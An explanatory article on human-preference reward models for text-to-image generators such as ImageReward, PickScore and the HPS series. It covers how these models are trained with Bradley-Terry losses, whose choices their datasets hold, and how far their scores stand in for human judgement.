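# Human-preference reward models for text-to-image generation, and how well they stand in for human judgement

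## What is a preference reward model for images?

A preference reward model for images, or scorer, is a neural network that predicts how much people would like a generated image. It takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. A higher number means people are more likely to prefer the image. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) describes how a scorer replaces a user study, with researchers collecting human judgements once, training the network on them, and then scoring new images without asking anyone. The best-known scorers are ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score series (HPS, HPSv2 and HPSv3).

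Researchers use scorers in three ways. They evaluate text-to-image models, or generators, by giving each the same list of prompts and averaging its images' scores. They select images by generating n images for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. They also train generators by adjusting the weights so that the images score higher.

### How a generator makes a picture

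Most generators are diffusion models. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality images. In training, random noise is mixed into a real picture at one of 1,000 levels, from almost none to nothing but noise, and the network learns to predict the noise that was added. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's estimate of the noise to remove a little of it, until a picture is left. In a text-to-image model, the prompt is encoded as numbers that steer the network at every step. The starting noise is random, so one prompt can lead to very different pictures, some much better than others.

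The training objective is the average squared difference between the real noise and the predicted noise. It includes no measure of what a viewer thinks of the picture. It is justified mathematically because minimising it roughly maximises the likelihood of the training data, so a network that does well on it will produce pictures like those in its training set, including the weak ones.

Likelihood is a poor guide to image quality. When Ho and colleagues trained on the exact likelihood bound instead of their simplified version, the models fit the data slightly better but produced visibly worse samples. The researchers also found that most of the information their models encoded described details too fine to see. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that most people who use diffusion models want something other than likelihood,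 such as images that look good. *PAST* (2026) still gives this as a reason for further training.

The pictures and captions used in pretraining are also noisy and unlike the prompts that users type, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) noted in *ImageReward*. They listed the resulting faults: wrong numbers of objects, duplicated or distorted limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content. Information about what people want therefore has to come from a source other than the pretraining data.

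### What the older measures leave out

Before preference scorers, researchers mostly relied on the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. Each image goes through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. The method then computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the features for each set, and measures how far apart the two sets are:

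FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging images with blur, noise, swirls and black rectangles, and it rose steadily as the damage grew.

FID does detect gross damage, but it can't score a single image, and it doesn't take the prompt into account. It also misses whatever its features miss. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that a network trained for recognition learns to ignore texture and sharpness, because it must still classify a blurry dog as a dog, while people notice both immediately. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) matched the mix of object classes that a recognition network found in the generated and real sets, and FID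 fell substantially although the images were no better. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that FID also treats the features as if they followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so it is only a proxy for the true distance between the two sets.

The CLIP score takes the prompt into account. CLIP uses one network for images and another for text, and places both in the same feature space, so that a picture and its caption are close together. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed using that closeness to judge captions written for photographs, and researchers later used it to judge images made from captions. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses the score for its original purpose, explains that CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs and that the score is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the text's,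 rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A high CLIP score means that the image and the text are about the same thing. The score was not designed to measure how good the image is, and it is only a loose measure of how well the image matches the prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, gave CLIP one image and two descriptions, one right and one wrong, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. CLIP picked the right description 48.9% of the time on a test of object positions and 55.4% on a test with the same objects in different arrangements.

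The LAION aesthetic predictor has the opposite gap, because it never sees the prompt and so doesn't penalize a beautiful picture of the wrong thing. It is a linear model on top of CLIP's image features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in its data are mostly artwork, which suggests that it may undervalue a plain and accurate photograph. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) mention in *Human Preference Score v2* that the makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, used the predictor to clean their training data, so it also influenced the generators themselves.

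Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by hand on 100 prompts from real users, then compared their ranking with those from FID, the CLIP score and ImageReward. The CLIP score's rank correlation with the human order was 0.60 and FID's was 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. FID placed Openjourney, the human judges' first choice, fifth. The exact numbers are weak evidence because the study covered only six generators, the researchers were the judges, and the FID figures came from a different set of prompts. ImageReward matched the human order exactly on the user prompts, but its correlation with that order fell to 0.77 when it scored images made from ordinary photo captions.

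### From choices to a score

A preference scorer learns from preference pairs. Each pair is two images for the same prompt, with a label marking the one a person chose. Asking people to choose between images avoids a problem with ratings, where one person's 7 may be another's 5.

A label only names a winner, though, and the scorer has to give each image a number. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that the chance of preferring one image to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

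P(A over B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%.

Training then needs a penalty for bad predictions. The standard one is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen image over rejected image)

Suppose a scorer gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the scorer predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, the loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37. If the person chose B, the loss is −log(0.31), or 1.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, and a wrong prediction has a stronger effect. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the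 second. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. With a gap of 3, the loss is 3.05 for a wrong prediction and 0.05 for a correct one.

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward with this loss. Wu and colleagues give a different-looking formula for HPSv2, but it is algebraically equivalent for two images. Su and colleagues still described the approach as standard in November 2026.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and a negative score does not imply that people dislike an image. Scores from different scorers are not comparable either. Openjourney averaged 0.26 under ImageReward, the highest of the six generators on the user prompts, while Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, report an average of 10.55 for the generator Kolors. This difference is not evidence that Kolors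 is better.

Scores for different prompts may not be comparable, even when they come from the same scorer. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so the loss would not change if the scorer added one constant to the scores of all images for a castle prompt and a different constant for a sandwich prompt. Generators can still be compared if they all get the same prompts, because the constants cancel.

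The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of people strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, as it would if nobody had a preference.

### Backbones, pointwise scorers and pairwise judges

Developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text, called the backbone, and adapt it with preference pairs. One such backbone, CLIP, processes the prompt and the image in separate networks and only then compares their outputs, giving a single similarity score. ImageReward uses BLIP, which was also trained to match images with text, to combine the features of prompt and image before a small extra network produces the score. Newer scorers often start from a vision-language model (VLM), a large language model that also takes images as input. Ma and colleagues argue that VLMs extract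 richer features than CLIP or BLIP.

All the scorers named so far are pointwise. They are trained on pairs of images, but once trained they score one image at a time, given its prompt. A pairwise judge takes two images together and picks one, which lets it compare details directly. However, it needs 28 calls to compare every pair in a set of eight images, while a pointwise scorer can rank the set in eight. A pairwise judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pointwise scoring can't produce such a cycle because each image has a fixed score.

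This distinction is independent of whether a scorer outputs a number or is a VLM that writes out a judgement in words, though people sometimes confuse the two. A VLM can describe the strengths and faults of a single image and then grade it, or it can compare two images. It can also act as a pointwise scorer without any preference training. Su and colleagues asked a VLM whether an image was a good picture of the prompt, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score.

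### From 2023 to 2026

ImageReward appeared in April 2023, built on BLIP. HPS, PickScore and HPSv2 followed that year, all adapted from CLIP. Apart from HPSv2, these models were trained mostly on images made by Stable Diffusion and its variants, and Wu and colleagues warned at the time that nobody had checked whether such models worked on other images. MPS, released in 2024 and also built on CLIP, split preference into several dimensions.

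HPSv3, released in August 2025, uses a VLM backbone, Qwen2-VL, and over a million human comparisons, some of which compare generated images with high-quality photographs. By then, judges that reason in words were an established alternative. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey from the same month, lists them as one of three kinds of reward for training image generators, alongside learned preference scores and plain metrics such as FID.

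The scorers of 2026 are partly a response to better generators. *HPSv3++* (June 2026) argues that HPSv3, which learned from the output of older generators, misjudges newer ones. It uses a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL, and adds separate human labels for looks and for prompt adherence, meaning how faithfully an image follows the prompt. *RubricRM* (August 2026) belongs to the generative branch and judges images against rubrics, or lists of criteria.

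Plain Bradley-Terry scorers are still in use. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) trains one on about 5 million Arena Leaderboard votes on images from more than 100 generators. Its developers say the score reflects overall preference but does not explicitly measure prompt adherence, so they add separate rewards for adherence. They also use PickScore, which was more than three years old by then, as a second preference reward.

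## Whose choices are the models trained on?

The well-known scorers were trained on the choices of two groups: users of image generators, who picked among pictures they had asked for, and paid workers, who judged pictures made from somebody else's prompt. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected users' choices for the first HPS, and Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, did so for PickScore. ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS were trained on paid workers' choices. Those for MPS came from the MHP dataset, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*. HPSv3 was trained on choices from both groups. The largest collection consists of votes by users of Arena, a company whose website lets people compare the output of competing models without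 knowing which model made it.

| Dataset | Collected by | Who chose | Prompts | Images | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 (2023) | Wu, Sun and colleagues | 2,659 Discord users | The users' own | Stable Diffusion | 25,205 |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | Kirstain and colleagues | 4,375 users of a web app | The users' own (37,523) | Stable Diffusion variants | 583,747 |
| ImageReward's data (2023) | Xu and colleagues | Workers from an annotation company | 8,878 from DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion | 136,892 |
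| HPD v2 (2023) | Wu and colleagues | 57 contract workers | DiffusionDB prompts and photo captions, cleaned by ChatGPT | Several types of generator, some photographs | 798,090 |
| MHP (2024) | Zhang and colleagues | 170 crowd workers, plus 28 inspectors | 66,389, some written by GPT-4 | Nine generators | 918,315 |
| HPDv3 (2025) | Ma and colleagues | Crowd workers (9 to 19 per pair) and Midjourney users | HPD v2's, users' own, captions of photographs | 16 generators, high-quality photographs | 1.17 million |
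| Arena votes (2025–26) | Arena | Users of its website | The users' own | Over 100 generators | About 5 million |

The training dataset affects how a reward model scores images. When Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 architecture separately on HPD v2, on Pick-a-Pic and on ImageReward's data, each version was the most accurate of the three on test pairs from its own source.

### What counts as one choice

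The last column of the table mixes units. In HPD v1, a choice is one image picked from a set of up to four. The winner is preferred to each of the others, but the losers are not ranked. The 25,205 choices yield 73,602 preference pairs.

HPD v2 gets more labels out of four images. Workers ranked all four from best to worst, and the ranking A, B, C, D contains six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Wu and colleagues had workers rank 107,515 groups for training, so the training set has 107,515 × 6 = 645,090 choices. The other 153,000 belong to the test set, where ten people ranked each group. (The figure of about 434,000 that often appears beside HPD v2 is the number of images. *FestDPO* (2026), which presents a method for training fast generators, gives it as the number of pairs.)

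Ranking four images produces six pairs quickly, but the pairs are not six separate judgements. Four images can be ranked in 24 ways, while six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes. One mistake can also affect several pairs, since a worker who puts the best image last gets three of the six wrong. Only one person ranked each training group, so there is no way to tell from the training data whether a second person would have agreed.

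Xu and colleagues used longer rankings for ImageReward. Workers dragged four to nine images into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. Images in the same slot were tied, so workers didn't have to invent a difference they didn't see, but the limit of two kept them from calling everything equal. Tied images produce no pair, so nine images give at most 32 of the 36 possible pairs. Each prompt produced about 15 pairs on average.

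Kirstain and colleagues tried three formats for Pick-a-Pic: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. They chose the last, which did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters. PickScore's training includes ties, treating each one as a 50% chance for each image.

In MHP and HPDv3, each label combines several people's judgements. For MHP, Zhang and colleagues averaged three workers' ratings for every pair. For HPDv3, nine or more workers judged each of the 652,000 newly annotated pairs used to train HPSv3, which amounts to at least 5.8 million judgements. HPDv3's lead over HPD v2 is therefore much larger when measured in judgements than in the totals shown in the table.

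### Users and paid workers

The preference labels in HPD v1 come from users of the Stable Foundation Discord server, who didn't know they were labelling data. They typed a prompt to a bot, which replied with several images, and they could then send one image back for refinement. Wu, Sun and colleagues downloaded the chat history and treated the image each user sent back as the preferred one. This cost almost nothing and recorded what people did when nobody was studying them. However, a user might send back an unfinished picture because it had promise, not because they liked it best, and researchers can't tell from the data which reason applied.

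Pick-a-Pic collected preferences through a website that showed users two images for a prompt and asked them to choose one or declare a tie. The site then replaced the losing image with a new one, and repeated this until the user changed the prompt. The researchers recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They required a Gmail or Discord login, banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the site at once, and limited each user to 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised periodically.

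Kirstain and colleagues argue that users are better judges than paid workers because users know what they wanted, while workers see only the prompt, which often describes the idea incompletely. This is a good argument for trusting users' labels, but their unstated wishes also make some of those labels harder to learn from. If a user picks an image because it fits something they never typed, a scorer given only the prompt and the images can't learn the reason, so the choice acts as noise in training.

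Users also select themselves, and people who choose to compare generated pictures are probably keener on certain subjects than the general public. Pick-a-Pic does at least keep anonymised user identifiers, though most training ignores them and pools everyone's choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to pick out the 631 users with the most pairs and fit rewards to their individual tastes. The dataset has grown since PickScore, and *FestDPO* describes a later version with 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts.

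Researchers who use paid workers can decide who takes part and what they look for. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues hired 57 contract workers, who first had to pass a test. If the groups of training images had been divided evenly, each worker would have ranked nearly 1,900 of them. A scorer that many researchers have used to measure human preference is therefore based on the choices of a fairly small number of people. The paper gives the pay as 20 or 25 yuan an hour (around three US dollars at the time) in one place, but describes it as undisclosed in another.

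Xu and colleagues recruited annotators through a professional annotation company. Candidates studied the guidelines and took a test, and the researchers rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers or with the other annotators. Nearly all of those hired (95.8%) had at least a college-level education. Inspectors checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones to another annotator. Zhang and colleagues started with 210 crowd workers for MHP and dropped 12 whose trial answers differed too much from the majority's. Inspectors then checked a fifth of the results.

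These tests remove people who click at random, but they also remove careful people with unusual taste, because both groups get low agreement scores.

The workers who rated images for ImageReward and HPD v2 were probably mostly in China. Wu and colleagues give pay in yuan, and Xu and colleagues' guidelines discuss what is inappropriate "in the Chinese cultural environment". The prompts came from an international Discord server, and many referred to Western artists and culture. Xu and colleagues attached machine translations and told workers to look up unfamiliar words in an image search. If a worker still didn't understand a term and it didn't seem to affect the scoring, the worker could judge the image without it, though the term might have mattered to the user who wrote the prompt, for example if it named an illustrator whose style they wanted.

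Ma and colleagues report that 56% of HPDv3's annotators were women and 89% were aged 18 to 40. The annotators included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues present the age profile as an advantage, saying it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", which is a narrower aim than predicting what people in general prefer.

### The prompts

Most of the paid workers judged images for prompts that came from users, often users of the same Discord server, Stable Foundation. HPD v1 was collected from that server, and so was DiffusionDB, a public database of about 1.8 million prompts. DiffusionDB supplied all the prompts for ImageReward's data and some of those for HPD v2 and MHP. HPDv3 reuses the prompts of HPD v2. The interests of one community of early Stable Diffusion users have therefore influenced five of the seven datasets.

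The people who wrote the prompts had quite specific interests. Wu and colleagues found that about 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes. One prompt that Xu and colleagues reproduce asks for a spaceship and waves in the styles of both Rutkowski and René Magritte, and adds the names of several pieces of 3D software. A scorer trained on such prompts is trained on many comparisons between good and bad fantasy paintings, and on fewer comparisons of other kinds of image. It doesn't directly learn that people prefer Rutkowski's style to other styles, because both images in a pair answer the same prompt.

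For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts to remove style words. They also added captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The resulting dataset leans less toward a few fashionable artists and has clearer descriptions for workers to judge images against. But the cleaned prompts are no longer what users typed, and the removed words could affect the images. Xu and colleagues found that, up to a point, images tended to get higher ratings when phrases like "8k" and "highly detailed" made up more of the prompt.

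Xu and colleagues kept the prompts' original wording and tried to select a varied set. They represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and linked the prompt to the 150 others closest to it in meaning. An algorithm then chose prompts one at a time, scoring each candidate based on how many of its linked prompts were still unchosen. This avoids picking hundreds of near-duplicates. Even so, prompts about people and art made up 65% of the final set.

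Repetition is a bigger problem in Pick-a-Pic, because users often stayed with one prompt for many rounds. Wu and colleagues calculated that 34.9% of its instances use prompts repeated more than 50 times. A scorer could become good at those prompts at the expense of others. To reduce this risk when training PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appeared. A prompt with 100 examples then has about as much total influence as a prompt with one. The weighting is part of PickScore's training, not the dataset, so anyone else who trains on the data has to apply it again.

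The later datasets correct the mix of subjects in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues sorted prompts into seven categories, found that some were rare, and had GPT-4 write more for those. After human checks, this added about 14,000 prompts, more than a fifth of the total. Ma and colleagues instead matched HPDv3 to the proportions in JourneyDB, a database of users' prompts, so common subjects stay common. They also allowed no more than 50 images per prompt, whereas the older datasets often have over 100. With a fixed number of labels, a developer has to choose between balancing the categories, which should help a scorer with rare subjects, and matching users' habits, which should improve its average performance on the requests people actually make.

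### The written rules

The instructions given to workers determine what "preferred" means when one image looks better and the other follows the prompt more closely. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues told workers to rank a more attractive, undistorted image above one that follows the prompt better. If a prompt asks for three cats, an image of two beautiful cats should therefore rank above one of three cats with blurred faces, and the scorer is trained to reproduce that ranking.

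A fixed rule makes workers more consistent because they no longer have to settle the conflict themselves each time. But the label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so the two cats get the same label as an image that was both prettier and more accurate.

Xu and colleagues' guidelines are similar, but with exceptions. They define three criteria: alignment with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. Fidelity means that things have the right shape and features, so Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn should have one horn. For most prompts, fidelity and harmlessness outrank alignment. But an image should rank higher if it clearly matches the text better, is only slightly worse on the other two criteria and avoids sensitive content. When two images match the text equally well but are harmful in different ways, the one more likely to harm the user ranks lower. If a worker can't tell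 which is more likely to do so, the images tie.

Because of the harmlessness rule, ImageReward's scores reflect some of the researchers' content policy as well as workers' preferences. Workers had to mark down violent, sexual or demeaning images even if the user had asked for them. Nudity was acceptable if the prompt called for artistic creation, but not in images of real people. A user who wants a gruesome horror picture may disagree with the resulting scores.

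Before ranking the images, the workers also rated each one from 1 to 7 for alignment, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for specific faults. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. Xu and colleagues found that problems with bodies were the most common fault, at an average of 21% across prompt categories. The ranking still combines all these judgements into a single order.

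Zhang and colleagues had workers score both images in every MHP pair from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. A worker could therefore record that one image was more beautiful but matched the prompt less well, and the MPS scorer can learn the dimensions separately. Each pair takes more work, and workers still decide for themselves how much each quality counts towards the overall score.

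Ma and colleagues told HPDv3's workers to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, to ignore image size, and not to judge only by how well the image fits the prompt. Elsewhere they list fit with the prompt, looks and overall coherence as the three things to assess. They set no fixed standard for trading these off, which leaves more to personal taste than the HPD v2 rule does.

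Pick-a-Pic's users had no such rules. Yet Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose better-looking images than CLIP did, though these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt. So the written instructions can't be the only reason that scorers favour looks, since many users seem to put looks ahead of faithfulness without being told to.

### How HPDv3 is different

By 2025 the images in the older datasets were out of date. Wu and colleagues had included several types of generator in HPD v2, but none more recent than Stable Diffusion 2.0. A scorer trained on such images has few good examples to learn from. Ma and colleagues added images from newer generators, including FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3, and photographs as examples of very high quality.

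They scored about 5 million images from the internet with an aesthetic model and kept the highest-scoring ones in each category, 57,759 in all. They trained this model themselves because the open-source one was strongly biased toward oil paintings. A vision-language model then described each photograph, and generators made images from the descriptions. Annotators compared these images with each other and with the original photographs.

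Including photographs widens the range of quality, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the generators. The prompt describes the photograph, so the photograph is bound to match it well. The photographs also got into the dataset because an aesthetic model scored them highly. And a photograph is a strange upper limit for requests such as a watercolour dragon, which no camera could have produced.

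HPDv3 also includes 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator popular with artists. Midjourney users get four images for a prompt and select one, and Ma and colleagues collected those selections from Discord. As with HPD v1, the choices are real, but the reasons for them are unknown.

For the rest of the dataset, Ma and colleagues used paid annotators who had passed an entry test. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and each applicant had to match their labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time. The test also excludes many people whose taste simply differs from the artists'. An applicant who agrees with the artists' labels on 70% of pairs, well above chance, would pass only about 24% of the time. The annotators are therefore crowd workers selected for having taste similar to artists'.

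Between 9 and 19 of these annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence of at least 95% went into training. Ma and colleagues also mention a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset. Confidence differs from the share of annotators who agreed. In one of their examples, eight of nine annotators (89%) gave the same answer, and the confidence was 98%. The calculation may account for each annotator's skill, since the examples list ability scores for some of them. Oddly, the examples describe annotators as identifying synthetic images, which is a different task from picking the better image.

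The filter produces clean labels, which make the scorer less likely to learn from labelling mistakes, but it also discards pairs on which people disagree. For example, if the rule required at least eight of nine people to agree, a pair would survive 93% of the time when 95% of the population prefers image A. When 70% prefers A, the pair would survive only 20% of the time, and the surviving votes would look almost unanimous. The scorer therefore trains on many easy decisions and few close ones. Close decisions matter a great deal for comparing two good generators, and a split vote can also indicate that people want different things.

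HPSv3's training data was less strictly filtered than this suggests. Ma and colleagues list 1.52 million training pairs, of which the 652,000 that passed the confidence rule make up only 43%. Another 350,000 are a random sample from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 come from ImageReward's data, and 150,000 are Midjourney users' choices. The last 250,000 come from HPD v2, and the researchers selected them using a model trained on a small, hand-picked set. Nearly half of the pairs were therefore collected for earlier scorers, with those scorers' prompts and instructions and mostly older images.

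### Arena's votes

Arena collects far more choices but has less control over who makes them. Its users write their own prompts and vote on images from current generators, so its data, unlike a finished dataset, continues to cover new models. The votes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* run from April 2025 to June 2026.

Open voting brings in noise. After analysing more than 4 million user prompts, ranging from fantasy art to logos and posters, Arena warned that vague or malformed prompts can distort its rankings. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes how the researchers removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training their scorer. For training generators, they also dropped prompts that were non-English, very short, or about obscure people or things. This makes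 the training more stable, but it leaves the generator untrained on kinds of prompts that real users write.

To test how much the number of votes matters, the same researchers took versions of their scorer trained on different numbers of votes and used each to train the same generator. An AI judge then compared the results with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with all 5.6 million. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes added 7 percentage points, while the further increase to 5.6 million, more than fiftyfold, added only 3.5. The difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes is too small to tell from chance, and the study used one random seed and an AI judge, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

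## How does a scorer learn from those choices?

Developers start from a pretrained backbone because even a million preference pairs would be too few to teach a network from scratch what a hand or an oil painting looks like. The main scorers differ in how the backbone combines the prompt with the image, how much of the backbone developers retrain, and what the network outputs.

### ImageReward: cross-attention and a small head

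ImageReward's backbone, BLIP, cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A 12-layer text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector too.

Cross-attention combines the two kinds of vector. For each token, the network scores how relevant every patch is and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the patch vectors to the token's vector. If the prompt is "a white dog in a red hat", the vector for "red" can take in information from the patches that show the hat. A small extra network, called the head, turns the combined features into one number. The head starts with random weights, while the rest of the network starts with BLIP's pretrained weights.

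Xu and colleagues found this network hard to train. It fitted the training pairs quickly and then overfitted, learning quirks of those pairs that didn't carry over to new images. Overfitting is easy on this dataset because its pairs come from fewer than 9,000 prompts, and pairs for the same prompt share images.

To fix this, Xu and colleagues froze part of the backbone so that training couldn't change what those layers had learned from millions of captioned images, while the other layers adapted to the preferences. Of the proportions they tried, freezing 70% of the transformer layers gave the best accuracy. The result also depended on the learning rate and batch size, so they searched over a grid of values and picked the best on a separate validation set.

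### PickScore and HPSv2: comparing two vectors

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's separate encoders for prompt and image. Each encoder outputs a single vector, and the score is the scaled similarity of the two. Kirstain and colleagues give this formula for PickScore:

score = T × (text vector · image vector)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If both vectors have length 1, this gives their cosine similarity. T is a multiplier that CLIP learns along with its other weights. T matters because the similarities of two images to the same prompt often differ by only a few hundredths. If they are 0.23 and 0.21, the gap is 0.02, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 50.5% chance that a person prefers the first image. With T = 100, the gap becomes 2 and the chance rises to 88%.

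This is the formula for the CLIP score, apart from the multiplier, but training on preferences changes the encoders. Each preference pair moves the prompt's vector towards the chosen image's vector and away from the rejected image's. If people usually choose the sharper image, the vectors for many kinds of prompts will shift in a direction that sharp images share. The similarity then measures a mixture of subject and quality, whereas CLIP's original measured mostly subject.

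A drawback of this design is that the image encoder works without the prompt, so its one vector has to hold everything that any prompt might mention, including small details. Cross-attention lets the network use the prompt to pick out the relevant patches. But with separate encoders, a program can encode an image once and then compare it with many prompts using little extra computation.

Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in less than an hour on eight GPUs, without searching for better settings. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 512,000 examples in total. This is less than one full pass through the 583,747 training examples, so the scorer had little opportunity to memorise them. Training also uses ties. A tie adds nothing to the loss when the two scores are equal and 0.08 when they are 0.8 apart, which gently pulls the scores together.

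Kirstain and colleagues also tried a loss closer to CLIP's own, in which the chosen image competes with the rejected image and with the images for every other prompt in the batch. They expected this to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. A likely reason is that most of the added competitors show different subjects, which CLIP can already tell apart, so training on them doesn't help it choose between two images of the same subject.

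### What one point means on the HPSv2 scale

The first HPS and HPSv2 use the same design as PickScore. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues retrained only some of CLIP's layers. They divide the similarity by a temperature τ rather than multiplying it by T, so T = 1/τ. When they report scores, they multiply the similarity by 100 instead, which gives a typical image a score of about 27.

To turn a gap in reported scores into a predicted preference, one needs to know τ. A gap of one point is a difference of 0.01 in similarity, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives

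P = sigmoid(0.01 / τ)

With τ = 0.01, this is sigmoid(1), or 73%. Wu and colleagues don't state HPSv2's final τ. Eval-Learn's *CLIP Score*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, gives a multiplier of about 100 for OpenAI's standard CLIP models, which corresponds to τ = 0.01. HPSv2 started from a different version of CLIP, so 73% is an estimate. If τ were 0.02, one point would mean only 62%.

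One point is a big difference on this scale. Wu and colleagues list average scores for 22 generators in *HPS v2*, the scorer's code repository, and the best ten lie between 27.26 and 27.86. With τ = 0.01, that gap of 0.6 corresponds to a predicted preference of 65% for the higher-scoring image. The gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 is 0.22, or 55%, and an improvement of 0.1 corresponds to about 52.5%. These percentages are only rough guides to how often one generator would win, because the gap varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

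Wu and colleagues released HPSv2.1 in early 2024. They say only that they trained it on "higher quality datasets", and mention no change to the architecture. It was slightly more accurate than HPSv2 on all three test sets they tried: 66.8% against 65.7% on ImageReward's, 84.1% against 83.3% on HPD v2's, and 74.8% against 73.2% on a new set of images from ten better generators.

HPSv2.1 also spreads its scores much more widely than HPSv2. The best and worst of the 22 generators are 4.3 points apart under HPSv2 and 16.8 points apart under HPSv2.1, and the gap between the two versions of Stable Diffusion grows from 0.22 to 1.03. Wu and colleagues warn that HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 scores can't be compared directly. The ranking also changes, with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 first under HPSv2 and fifth under HPSv2.1. A result labelled just "HPSv2" is ambiguous because it could come from either version.

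HPSv2's reported accuracy of 83.3% on the HPD v2 test set is too high, though probably only slightly, because Wu and colleagues used the same test set to choose its training settings. Some of those settings will have done best there by luck, which won't carry over to new images. Both Xu and colleagues and Kirstain and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing settings or checkpoints on separate validation data. The error matters when two scorers are within a point of each other on that test set.

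### HPSv3: a mean and a spread

Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion weights. It processes image patches and prompt tokens together, so information can pass between them in every layer of the language model. They added a head like ImageReward's on top and trained the whole network for two passes over 1.5 million pairs, using 48 GPUs.

HPSv3's head outputs two numbers for each image. One is a mean, μ, which serves as the score. The other is a spread, σ, which describes how uncertain that score is. Ma and colleagues treat the true score as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread. To predict a preference, they average the Bradley-Terry probability over all the values that the two scores might take:

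P(A over B) = average of sigmoid(r_A − r_B), with r_A drawn from N(μ_A, σ_A) and r_B from N(μ_B, σ_B)

Training still minimises the log loss, and with both spreads at zero it is ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Wider spreads pull the prediction towards 50%.

The spread is added because some labels are wrong, and a wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large loss. Suppose image A scores 3 points higher than image B, but B is labelled as the preferred image. If A's spread rises from zero to 3 while B's stays at zero, the predicted preference for A falls from 95% to 81%, and the loss falls from 3.05 to 1.64. The gradient, which determines how strongly this label pushes the two scores together, falls from 0.95 to 0.41.

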